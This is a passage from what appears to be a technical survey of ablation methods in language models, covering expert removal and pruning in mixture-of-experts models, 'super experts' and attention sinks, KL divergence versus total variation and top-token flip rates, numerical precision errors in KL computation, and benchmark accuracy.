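| Zero its output | B 0.27 | 1.1 |
| Zero its output, rescale the rest | B 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Bar it from selection | B 0.73, C 0.27 | 4.5 |
| Pass its weight to C | B 0.27, C 0.73 | 5.5 |

Suppose the router sends a token to two experts, A and B, and gives A almost three quarters of the total weight. Zeroing A's output deletes only one term from the layer's sum, as with a head, but later layers then receive a much smaller update than usual. Rescaling B's weight to restore the total nearly quadruples B's contribution, so the experiment no longer changes A alone.

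Barring A is a more practical test, since it measures how well the model does without this expert when the router can pick another. The result combines the effect of removing A with the effect of adding its replacement, C. If C happens to do similar work, A will look unimportant even though the intact model relies on it.

In a layer that applies the softmax to all four experts before selection, the weights start at 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The output then also depends on when A is removed. Removing A's score before the softmax gives B a weight of 0.67 and C a weight of 0.24, for an output of 4.1. Removing A after the softmax leaves B at 0.24 and C at 0.09, for an output of 1.5. Without more detail, "masking" an expert in a paper could refer to either method.

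These choices also affect pruning, the permanent removal of experts to save memory. In *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that deleting entries from the router hurt performance and shifted a heavy load onto a few of the remaining experts. Irureta and colleagues used an optimiser to choose what to do with each removed expert's slot. In OLMoE, average accuracy was 45.7% when the optimiser could only bar experts, and 46.3% when it could also forward their weight to a remaining expert. Spreading that weight over up to three experts raised accuracy to 47.7%, but could require running more experts per token.

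### Do routing statistics predict the damage?

Many pruning methods rank experts by statistics from ordinary runs, such as how often the router selects them, and remove the lowest-ranked. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict the effect of removing an expert's output at a particular token.

They used OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and computed four statistics for each routed expert over a body of text:

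- **Utilisation rate:** how often the router selects the expert.
- **Activation norm:** how large its output is.
- **Mean routing weight:** its average weight when selected.
- **Activation standard deviation:** how much its output varies.

With five layers per model, there were 60 tests. For each test, they sampled 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position, they ranked the active routed experts by the statistic, zeroed the output of the highest-ranked expert at that position only, and recorded the change in the loss for the next token. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked expert. If the statistic tracks importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should raise the loss more on average than removing the lowest-ranked one.

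They measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. They counted a result only if a t-test gave p < 0.0025, a threshold that allows for 20 tests per model, and a Wilcoxon test agreed. The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate it.

No statistic passed in any layer of any model, and every *d* was below 0.23. Engmann and colleagues conclude that statistics of this kind don't support predictions about removing an expert at a given token. They also describe the signs of the effects as inconsistent across layers, as would be expected by chance, but a count of the signs in their results only partly supports this description.

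| Statistic | Positive effects, of 15 | Range of *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rate | 10 | −0.13 to 0.16 |
| Activation norm | 14 | −0.10 to 0.16 |
| Mean routing weight | 8 | −0.10 to 0.13 |
| Activation standard deviation | 12 | −0.10 to 0.22 |

If activation norm were useless and its 15 tests were independent, 14 or more of the effects would be positive about once in 2,000 times. The true odds are less extreme, because the tests may not be fully independent and activation norm is the most consistent of four statistics, but a weak real effect still seems likely. The average *d* for activation norm is 0.065. If the differences followed a bell curve, the expert with the larger norm would matter more at about 53% of tokens, which is of little use for predicting any single removal.

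The tests could easily have missed an effect this small. With 200 tokens and a significance threshold of 0.0025, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if *d* is about 0.27. Detecting a *d* of 0.065 as reliably would take about 3,500 tokens per test.

Engmann and colleagues ran a control to address this concern. They ranked the active experts by their actual routing weight at the token in question, which a pruning method can't know in advance. In the last layer of OLMoE, removing the expert with the highest weight did reliably more harm than removing the one with the lowest (*d* = 0.231, p = 0.0013). The difference was not significant in any of the other 14 layers tested. They argue that the control rules out a lack of statistical power, because an effect was detectable with the same number of tokens.

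That argument is weaker than it looks, because an effect of 0.231 is much larger than one of 0.065, and detecting the larger effect is little evidence that the smaller one would be detected. Engmann and colleagues also seem to have applied different standards in the two experiments. In Qwen's last layer, activation standard deviation had a *d* of 0.222 and a t-test p-value of 0.002, but they rejected it because the Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The Wilcoxon p-value for the OLMoE control was 0.019, which is also above that experiment's corrected threshold of 0.01. Both results would fail if the Wilcoxon test had to meet the corrected threshold and pass if 0.05 were enough.

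### How many experts one token can lose

In a second experiment on OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed several of a token's eight active experts at once, starting with those that had the highest routing weights. The table shows the average rise in loss, in nats, over 500 tokens. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 15 is the last.

| Layer | One removed | Two removed | Four removed | Seven removed |
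|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

In layers 0 to 9, removing seven of a token's eight experts raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats on average. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431 nats on average, and a minority of tokens accounted for most of that increase. The median increase was below 0.02 nats in every layer, but in the last layer the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats for one token in twenty. An increase of 2.6 nats divides the probability of the actual next token by about 14.

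The early layers also have bad cases. In at least one early layer, one token in twenty lost about 0.7 nats, enough to halve its probability. An average of 0.08 nats can therefore include some serious errors.

The last layer may be more sensitive partly because no later layer can compensate for the removed expert. Removing an expert also shifted the residual stream about 41 times as far in layer 15, the last layer, as in layer 0. The size of the shift can't be the whole explanation, though, because it grew by a similar factor in Qwen1.5-MoE, where routing weight didn't predict damage in the last layer.

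Engmann and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They removed experts at single tokens, whereas pruning removes them at every token and is often followed by retraining. Their intervals are wide, about 0.14 either side of each *d*, so they don't claim that the true effects are zero. All three models have many experts per layer, so the results may not carry over to models with few, such as Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight.

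### Why some pruning rankings still work better

Engmann and colleagues suggest that pruning works because early layers are so redundant that most ways of choosing which experts to remove work about equally well. If so, random removal should do about as well as any ranking. Irureta and colleagues tested this on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score 34.4%. The table shows average accuracy after they removed half of the routed experts, with the standard deviation across random draws. REAP ranks experts by the size of their output multiplied by their routing weight.

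| Model | Intact | Random | Frequency | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 65.3% | 42.1% ± 1.1 | 41.3% | 44.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 65.8% | 48.5% ± 6.1 | 51.3% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 62.4% | 48.7% ± 0.5 | 55.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.0% | 37.1% ± 1.2 | 56.5% | 61.4% |

The OLMoE results fit the suggestion fairly well, since ranking experts by frequency did no better than removing them at random, and REAP did only slightly better. But in Qwen3-30B-A3B, REAP beat random removal by 24 points.

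Other studies also find that the ranking matters, but they disagree on how well frequency works. *Mosaic Pruning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE, each pruned to two sizes. Frequency did worse than random removal in three of the four cases, while keeping the experts that best preserved each layer's output beat random removal in all four. *MoRA* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learned a score for each expert by training small adjustments to the router. With half of its experts removed, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 65.3% on nine benchmarks when the learned scores were used to choose the experts, and 57.5% when frequency was used.

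Sun and colleagues also barred experts one at a time and let the router choose again. Among the higher-scoring half of each layer's experts, the learned scores tracked the resulting loss more consistently than frequency did. But they measured this loss on a tenth of their calibration text and had learned the scores on text from the same source, so fresh text would make a fairer test.

Jaiswal and colleagues compared 16 ways of scoring experts in Mixtral. Removing the experts with the smallest activation norms worked best overall, but the removal procedure mattered as much as the score. Perplexity rose from 7.44 to 14.74 when they removed half of the experts in one step, compared with 17.08 for random removal. It rose only to 10.44 when they removed one expert per layer at a time and recomputed the scores after each round. Removing some experts evidently changes how important the others are,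 which a ranking fixed at the start doesn't reflect.

A good ranking also has to account for similarity between experts, because scoring each one separately can favour several near-duplicates and leave out an expert with a distinct role. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, used selected experts to build a smaller model without a router, and trained it to imitate the original. Accuracy differed by 5.7 points between the best and worst of seven selection methods, and the best one penalised experts with similar outputs.

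These results are compatible with those of Engmann and colleagues because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. The single-token test compares only experts active at the same token, so it ignores how often each is used, while pruning damage depends directly on frequency of use. If removing either of two experts does 0.02 nats of damage at each token where it is active, and one is active on 20% of tokens and the other on 5%, then removing the first does an average of 0.004 nats of damage per token and removing the second does 0.001. Frequency would rank the two correctly for pruning but would not predict their effects at a token where both are active.

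A small advantage, such as one at 53% of tokens, is nearly undetectable in 200 positions but can matter over the thousands of questions in a benchmark. Even if a layer still works after losing seven experts at one token, it may not work when half of all experts are missing from every layer at every token, because the other layers and positions are then less able to compensate.

The single-token test also misses damage to later tokens, because it records only the loss at the position where the expert was removed. In some models, that damage is severe.

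### Super experts

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen3-30B-A3B depends heavily on 3 of its 6,144 experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. Skipping these experts raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.70 to 59.86, while skipping three random experts from the same layers left it at 8.70.

They call such experts super experts and identify them by their outputs, which contain some values far larger than those in other experts' outputs. The table shows average accuracy after removing the super experts and after removing the same number of randomly chosen experts from the same layers.

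| Model | Removed | Intact | Without super experts | Random, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.2% | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 67.8% | 49.4% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.6% | 1.8% | 75.5% |

The tests for DeepSeek-R1 were different and harder, mostly in mathematics and programming. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which studies of routed experts do not remove.

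*What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) reports no super experts in OLMoE or in Moonlight, another mixture-of-experts model. Removing the closest candidate in OLMoE made almost no difference. The same paper confirms the two super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite with a different ablation, which routed their tokens to other experts instead of skipping them. Removing them this way still left average accuracy 8.9 points lower than removing two other experts from the same layers.

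Super experts may explain part of the gap between random and ranked pruning. If an experimenter removes a random quarter of the experts from every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, all three super experts remain only 42% of the time, and if the experimenter removes half, 12.5% of the time. When Irureta and colleagues removed a random quarter, the average was 49.7% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, as one might expect if some draws removed a critical expert and others didn't. The standard deviation for OLMoE was 1.0 points.

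Jaiswal and colleagues report two results for removing one random expert per layer from Mixtral, a perplexity of 11.25 when removing them in one step and 7.94 when removing them in rounds. Removing one expert per layer takes only one round, so the two procedures are the same and the difference probably comes from which experts were drawn. Mixtral's only super expert is one of eight in its layer, so a random draw has a one-in-eight chance of removing it. A ranking can therefore do much better than random removal just by avoiding one or two experts, much as the first layer dominated the random control of Borobia and colleagues.

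### Does the collapse reveal a function?

Removing its super experts reduced the share of competition mathematics problems that Qwen3-30B-A3B solved from 88% to 1.4%, and in nearly every answer the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Despite this drop, the way these experts affect the model suggests that their function is not to do mathematics.

Su and colleagues traced the effect to the first token of the text. The router gives the super experts very high scores for this token, whatever the text is about. The experts then add a few enormous values to the token's residual stream, and later heads attend mostly to that position, which researchers call an attention sink. Because attention weights add up to one, a head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add. The first token's value vector is small, so attending to it adds almost nothing. Removing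 the super experts cut attention to the first token by about 90% in many layers, and heads that would otherwise have added little mixed in content from other tokens.

This explains why removing three experts can disrupt every task. It may also explain why mathematics suffers most, even if those experts have no special link to it. Solving a mathematics problem takes hundreds of tokens, each dependent on the ones before, so errors accumulate, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one choice. Removing the super experts lowered the same model's score on an easy set of science questions only from 79.5% to 76.1%.

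Removing a much smaller part of the model than a whole expert can also cause damage. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, deleting one weight out of millions in each of the three super experts was enough to make the output repetitive. *Less is MoE* (2026) describes a milder effect in Qwen1.5-MoE, where masking twelve internal dimensions of the feed-forward computation weakened the attention sink in the middle layers. Removing a whole expert can't separate the effect of a few weights or dimensions from the effect of everything else the expert computes.

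Su and colleagues also suggest a more specific function. They found that features linked to such weights respond strongly to the end-of-text marker, and propose that a model without super experts can no longer detect when to stop. The evidence is thin because it comes from Llama-3.2-1B, which has no experts, and shows when the features are active rather than what they cause. Losing the attention sink could also produce the same endless repetition.

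The collapse does reveal a general function of super experts, which is to supply a signal that keeps attention stable throughout the model. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) compares such extreme values to bias terms (constants that a network adds whatever its input) because the values hardly vary in size between texts. If the comparison is right, zeroing a super expert mostly removes a constant, which is the same problem that zero ablation has with attention heads.

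An experimenter could test this by replacing the super expert's output on the first token with its average over many texts. If the model then works normally, the expert's main contribution is that constant output. If performance recovers on other tasks but stays poor on mathematics, there is better reason to look for a role specific to mathematics.

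## Measuring the change in output with KL divergence

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) reduces the difference between the intact and the ablated model's next-token probabilities to one number per position in a text. If $p$ is the intact model's next-token distribution and $q$ is the ablated model's,

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. The log ratio is the drop in token $v$'s log-probability after the ablation, and the sum averages this drop over the tokens that the intact model would produce. A KL divergence of 0.226 nats means that, for tokens drawn from the intact model, the ablated model's probability is on (geometric) average $e^{-0.226}$, or 80%, of the original.

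*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) lists the textbook properties of KL divergence, which is never negative and is infinite if the ablated model gives zero probability to a token that the intact model could produce. In theory, a softmax never outputs an exact zero, but a computer can round a tiny probability down to zero.

### Running the comparison

1. Give the intact model a prompt and record its response.
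2. Feed the same prompt and response to the ablated model, and record its next-token distribution at each position of the response.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the two models at each position.
4. Average over the positions in a response, then over prompts.

In the second step, called teacher forcing, the ablated model predicts each token of a fixed text instead of continuing from its own output. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use it in their study of attention heads so that the original and ablated models have the same context. Otherwise, one different token early on would make their texts diverge, and later differences would partly reflect what each model had already written.

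Those later differences can be large. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention layers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and let the intact and pruned models each write their own answer. The two models' probabilities were close at the first step, when both had read only the prompt, but diverged sharply once each model began reading its own tokens. Teacher forcing leaves out the differences that build up this way, so it measures the immediate effect of an ablation at each token.

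KL divergence compares the ablated model's output with the intact model's, so it doesn't require correct answers. It therefore works for a prompt such as "Describe a world where water is scarce", which has no single right response. But without correct answers, it can't distinguish a change that corrects a mistake from one that introduces a mistake.

### Which text, and which direction

The model can write the response in the first step by sampling, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, or by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The advantage of sampling is that when text is sampled from the first of two models, the divergences at each token add up, in expectation, to the divergence between the models' distributions over whole texts. This follows from the chain rule for KL divergence. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence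 Between Language Models* (2025) proves that computing the exact divergence at each position of sampled texts gives an unbiased estimate of this total. A mean of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 200-token response.

Greedily generated text is easier to reproduce but can become repetitive. When Felicio had instruction-tuned models continue raw text greedily, 99–100% of the Gemma models' continuations repeated more than half of their four-token sequences. Felicio discarded those texts because, during repetition, the model gives each next token a probability close to 1, so an intervention rarely changes which token is most likely. Existing text, such as an encyclopedia article, avoids loops and lets every model read identical tokens, but it may differ from what the model would write.

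When responses differ in length, the result also depends on whether KL divergence is averaged over responses or over tokens. If one response has 20 tokens with a mean of 0.10 nats and another has 180 tokens with a mean of 0.01 nats, the average over responses is 0.055 nats and the average over tokens is 0.019 nats.

KL divergence depends on which model comes first. Suppose the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the ablated model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With the intact model first, the divergence is 0.10 nats. With the ablated model first, it is 0.37 nats, because the second token, whose probability has risen a hundredfold, then has a weight of 0.1 in the average instead of 0.001. The intact model usually comes first. This order is suited to measuring how an ablation affects the original model's predictions, but it is less sensitive to unlikely tokens that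 the ablated model has started to favour.

### Two worked cases

In the first case, the intact model is almost undecided between two tokens, and the ablation moves 2 points of probability from one to the other:

$$0.48\log\frac{0.48}{0.46}+0.47\log\frac{0.47}{0.49}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.05}=0.0204-0.0196+0=0.0008$$

In the second, the intact model strongly prefers one token and the ablated model prefers it less:

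$$0.90\log\frac{0.90}{0.60}+2\times0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.20}=0.365-0.139=0.226$$

| Intact | Ablated | KL (nats) | Total variation | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.47, 0.05 | 0.46, 0.49, 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.02 | changes |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.226 | 0.30 | stays |

The second divergence is about 270 times the first, but only the first ablation changes the top-ranked token and therefore the output under greedy decoding. Under sampling, the second ablation raises the chance of picking one of the two unlikely tokens from 10% to 40%.

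Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_v|p(v)-q(v)|$$

Total variation distance is the total probability that moves from some tokens to others. KL divergence has no upper limit, but total variation distance has a maximum of 1, reached when the two models share no possible next token.

A small KL divergence limits how much probability can move. Pinsker's inequality, $\text{TV}\le\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, limits the total variation to at most 0.021 in the first case and 0.34 in the second. The same limit applies to averages, so if the mean KL divergence is 0.005 nats, the mean total variation is at most 0.05.

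Whether the top token can change also depends on its lead in probability over the second token. Felicio proves that a change requires a total variation of at least half that lead. For another token to overtake the top one, the top token's loss and the other token's gain must together cover the gap between them, and neither can exceed the total variation. In the first case the lead is 0.01, so a total variation of 0.005 could be enough. In the second the lead is 0.85, so the total variation would have to be at least 0.425, but it was only 0.30.

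*ProvenAI* (2026), which studies the effect of removing evidence from a model's prompt, gives a related bound for KL divergence. If the intact model gives its top token a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ below one half, then the top token can change only if the divergence is at least $2(\tfrac12-\varepsilon)^2$ nats. For a top token at 0.90, this is 0.32 nats. The bound does not apply where the top token has a probability of 0.48, and such close calls are where small ablations change a greedy model's output.

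### What an average can hide

Suppose an ablation has no effect on 999 tokens out of 1,000 and causes a KL divergence of 5 nats at the remaining one. The mean is 0.005 nats, the same as if every token had a divergence of 0.005, for example because two equally likely candidates shifted to 55% and 45%. But if the intact model was nearly certain of the one affected token, a divergence of 5 nats means that the ablated model gives it a probability of less than 1%. If that token is a digit in a calculation, the error could make the final answer wrong.

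Jiang and Jin (2026), in *KVSculpt*, found such concentration when they compressed the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens. On one passage, the mean KL divergence was 0.117 nats over 128 tokens, but five tokens accounted for 82% of the total, and one of them reached 7.17 nats. The other 123 tokens averaged about 0.022 nats. The mean also varied between texts, from 0.008 to 0.143 nats over five passages with the same method and degree of compression.

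The first token of a response can dominate the mean in the same way. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) compares two modes of a model, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The divergence between the modes was 17 to 20 nats at the first response token and 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token after that. In a 500-token response, one token at 18 nats would raise the mean from 0.025 to about 0.061. The paper excludes the first token from the average, which is reasonable if the question is about the rest of the response. Reporting the median and the highest percentiles alongside the mean would show either kind of concentration.

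Ablating a single head usually produces a very small mean KL divergence. Bell ablated the 60 heads in five layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, and the largest KL divergence was 0.005 nats, while the median in the first layer was 0.0014. The mean alone doesn't show whether the output changed slightly everywhere or substantially in a few places.

### From KL divergence to changed top tokens

Felicio measured how often a given KL divergence changes the top-ranked token, using 802 altered copies of 19 language models. The copies covered nine kinds of alteration:

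- three methods of rounding weights to fewer bits
- three methods of setting individual weights to zero
- less precise storage of keys and values
- removal of whole layers
- Gaussian noise on the weights

All but the last are ways to compress a model. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text with teacher forcing, and recorded the mean KL divergence, the mean total variation and the flip rate, which is the share of positions where the top token changed.

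For one model on one text, the flip rate grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. To see why, let $\Delta z_v$ be the change in token $v$'s logit. The ablated probabilities are the intact ones multiplied by $e^{\Delta z_v}$ and rescaled to add up to one. He and colleagues insert this into the definition and get

$$\text{KL}=\log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\Delta z}\right]-\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta z]\approx\tfrac12\,\text{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

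where the mean and variance weight each token by its intact probability. As with noise on the weights, doubling a small change roughly quadruples the divergence. In the first worked case, half the variance is 0.00084, the same as the exact divergence to two digits. In the second, it is 0.144 against an exact 0.226, because the approximation holds only for small changes.

A flip depends on the gap $g$ between the top two logits. If the ablation changes that gap by an amount $s$, the top token changes only where $g$ is smaller than $s$ and the shift goes against the leader. For small $s$, the share of positions with a gap below $s$ is about $\rho s$, where $\rho$ is the density of gaps near zero. If shifts go against the leader half the time, then

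$$\text{flip rate}\approx\tfrac12\,\rho s$$

With a density of 0.1 per nat, a shift of 0.2 nats changes the top token at 1% of positions, and a shift of 0.4 nats changes it at 2%. Doubling the shift doubles this flip rate but quadruples the KL divergence. These rates assume that half of the shifts go against the leading token. Felicio checked this at positions with small gaps and found a median of 50.4%.

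The square root of the KL divergence predicted the flip rate well up to about 0.25 nats, but above 1 nat it predicted too few flips. When Felicio rounded weights to 2 bits, 94–100% of the top tokens changed, so the flip rate could hardly rise further.

### Why total variation tracks the flip rate

Total variation matched the flip rate almost one to one. The median ratio of flip rate to total variation across the 802 copies was 1.05, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29. A mean total variation of 0.03 therefore usually meant that about 3% of the top tokens had changed.

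This holds only for averages over many positions. In the worked cases, a flip occurred at a total variation of 0.02 but not at one of 0.30.

A simplified model with two competing tokens explains the match. With a gap of $g$, the leader's probability is $P(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$, which rises from ½ at a tie towards 1. A small shift $s$ changes this probability, and so the total variation, by $P'(g)\,s$. If gaps of every size are equally common, with density $\rho$, the average over positions is

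$$\rho s\int_0^\infty P'(g)\,dg=\rho s\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac12\,\rho s$$

which equals the flip rate. Positions where the model is confident contribute little to either quantity.

Real models differ from this picture in two ways. Large gaps are less common than gaps near zero, which raises the number of flips per unit of total variation. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that these effects largely cancel, because both are stronger in texts with many plausible next tokens. The match is an empirical result and isn't mathematically guaranteed. The proven upper limit on the flip rate is typically about six times the rate Felicio measured.

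### Why one KL value can mean four different flip rates

One can convert KL divergence into a flip rate, the share of top tokens that change, by multiplying its square root by a factor that depends on the model and the text. That factor ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, so a mean KL divergence of 0.01 nats corresponds to a flip rate between 1.3% and 5.7%. For a single model, changing only the text changed the factor by 1.6 to 2.6 times.

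Most of this variation comes from averaging over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose two texts each have a mean KL divergence of 0.01 nats. In the first, every token has a divergence of 0.01, while in the second, one token in a hundred has a divergence of 1 and the rest have 0. The square root of the mean is 0.1 for both texts, but the mean of the square roots is 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The mean of the square roots is a better guide to flips because flips occur token by token.

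Felicio divides the mean of the square roots of the per-token divergences by the square root of their mean. The result is 1 when the divergence is spread evenly across tokens and falls as it concentrates on fewer of them. Its median was 0.38 on grade-school maths problems, where most tokens are nearly certain and the divergence is concentrated on a few, and 0.75 on ordinary text. Differences in this ratio accounted for 70% of the variation in the conversion factor, measured on a logarithmic scale. Total variation needs no conversion after averaging because it grows in proportion to the shift at each token.

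This problem matters in practice when a reader compares two reported numbers. Felicio took all pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the model with more flips had the lower divergence.

| Pair | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

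KL divergence is thus a dependable way to rank alterations of one model on one text, though comparing different kinds of alteration requires some caution. Felicio tested this on Python programs, which the main study had not used. At equal KL divergence, one method of zeroing weights changed a median of 21% more top tokens than expected from the other methods, and the largest deviation for any method was 43%. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. It varied more in a later test on three new models, falling to 0.91 on code for Mistral-Nemo.

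### Whether the conversion applies to ablated heads

None of the nine kinds of alteration removed attention heads. Removing whole layers came closest, and it was the only kind that deviated reliably from the common curve. It produced 5.5% fewer flips than predicted from the other kinds, though it accounted for only 24 of the 802 copies. The deviation is small, but it gives some reason to expect that deleting components differs from rounding or adding noise.

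The assumption most likely to fail is that shifts go against the leading token half the time. A name mover head in GPT-2 small raises the logit of the correct name, so removing it should usually lower that name's probability. In the two-token model, shifts that always go against the leading token would give two flips per unit of total variation instead of one, and shifts that always favour it would give none. Averaging over varied text may bring the ratio back towards one, since a head that favours the leading token in some sentences can oppose it in others. There is no reason to rely on a ratio of one for a narrow task.

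For removed experts, the evidence is also indirect. Felicio applied the same tests to compressed copies of OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the flip rate was 1.03 to 1.21 times the total variation on the main texts. Compression to 4 bits per weight changed the set of selected experts in 40–57% of token-layer pairs, but forcing the routers to make the intact model's choices removed only 7–15% of the flips. Picking a slightly different expert may disturb the output much less than losing an expert altogether.

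An experimenter who can run both models can count changed top tokens directly instead of converting from a divergence. The count takes the same teacher-forced run as computing a divergence, and Felicio recommends it where exact agreement matters. But it can mislead for very small effects. Many models compute logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format so coarse that the top two logits were exactly equal at a median of 1.2% of positions. Any disturbance can break such a tie, so Felicio recomputed the logits in 32-bit precision before analysing positions where the top two were close.

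### When software gets small values wrong

Low precision can also introduce errors into KL divergence. In the first worked case, the two terms were 0.0204 and −0.0196. If they are rounded to three decimals before being added, they become 0.020 and −0.020, and the divergence comes out as zero instead of 0.0008. The smaller the change in the probabilities, the more completely the terms cancel and the larger the rounding error is relative to the divergence.

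Yang, Tang and colleagues showed in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (November 2026) that this affects the standard KL functions in PyTorch, a software library used in much language model research. Users had reported negative divergences since 2019, and the usual advice was to replace them with zero. That hides the impossible values but leaves the positive ones, many of which are also wrong.

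In one test, Yang and colleagues rounded the weights of one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and ranked its 28 layers by the resulting KL divergence. The true divergences ranged from 0.000036 to 0.00026 nats. With 16-bit probabilities, a standard function gave a negative mean for 24 of the 28 layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order. One function in bfloat16 put 158 pairs in the wrong order. In 32-bit precision, every function gave the correct order.

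Yang and colleagues' test on circuits is closer to head ablation. They removed individual connections between components of GPT-2 models and scored each connection by the KL divergence its removal caused. The models had to complete sentences with names in one task and ranges of years with a later year in the other. The researchers counted a score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off.

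| Task and model | Wrong scores, 32-bit | Wrong scores, 16-bit | Top 1,000 recovered, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 19% | 81% | 96% |
| Years, GPT-2 small | 46% | 7% | 70% |
| Names, GPT-2 medium | 59% | 81% | 38% |

In 32-bit precision, the 1,000 highest-scoring connections were correct in all three settings. The errors were in the smallest scores, and on the name task in GPT-2 small, no score above 0.000001 nats was wrong. These errors could change which connections pass a very low threshold, but not which ones matter most. Errors in the 16-bit scores are more serious because most of the top 1,000 connections in GPT-2 medium were wrong.

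The repair is to compute the divergence from logits and to arrange the sum so that nothing large cancels. Because both sets of probabilities add up to one, each token's term can be written as

$$p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}-p(v)+q(v)$$

without changing the total. This quantity is never negative. In the first worked case, the terms become 0.00043, 0.00041 and 0. Rewriting the formula isn't enough by itself, because probabilities that the computer has already rounded carry their own errors. Yang and colleagues therefore start from the differences between the two models' logits and use functions that stay accurate near zero.

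An exact formula doesn't remove noise from a model's own calculations. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the median score was 0.00021 nats when the model ran in 16-bit precision and 0.0000009 in 32-bit precision. Yang and colleagues computed both rankings of connections accurately from the logits, but the correlation between them was only 0.63.

They also measured the divergence between two runs of the same unaltered Qwen model, one processing the text in a single pass and the other going token by token with stored keys and values. In bfloat16, the divergence was 0.0011 nats, and the top token differed at 1.9% of positions. Switching to another implementation of attention raised these figures to 0.039 nats and 8.0%. In 32-bit precision, the divergence was below 10⁻¹⁰ nats and no top token changed.

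A divergence of 0.0011 nats is close to the median Bell found for removing a head from the first layer of GPT-2 small. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it shows that an effect of that size could come from a change in how the software runs the model. Running the intact and ablated models with identical settings avoids most of this noise, and comparing two runs of the intact model measures what remains.

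## Measuring the loss with benchmark accuracy

KL divergence measures how far an ablation moves a model's predictions, but not whether the model gets worse at anything. To test that, experimenters compare the accuracy of the intact and ablated models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A fall from 78% to 38% on school maths problems is easy to understand. But accuracy records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it can miss real damage. It also records some damage that has little to do with the ability being tested.

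### Floors, ceilings and guessing

GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 sums right, so ablation could not lower its accuracy on them. It got 99.5% right on the copying task, so its accuracy there could fall a long way. But accuracy still misses small losses, because an answer counts as right until another word becomes more probable than the right one.

On multiple-choice questions, the floor is the score that guessing would get, such as 25% with four options. A fairer measure of what survives an ablation subtracts this guessing level $g$ from both scores:

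$$\text{share retained}=\frac{a_{\text{ablated}}-g}{a_{\text{intact}}-g}$$

Random guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, so a fall in accuracy from 70% to 40% leaves a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The same fall on open-answer questions leaves 57% of the original score.

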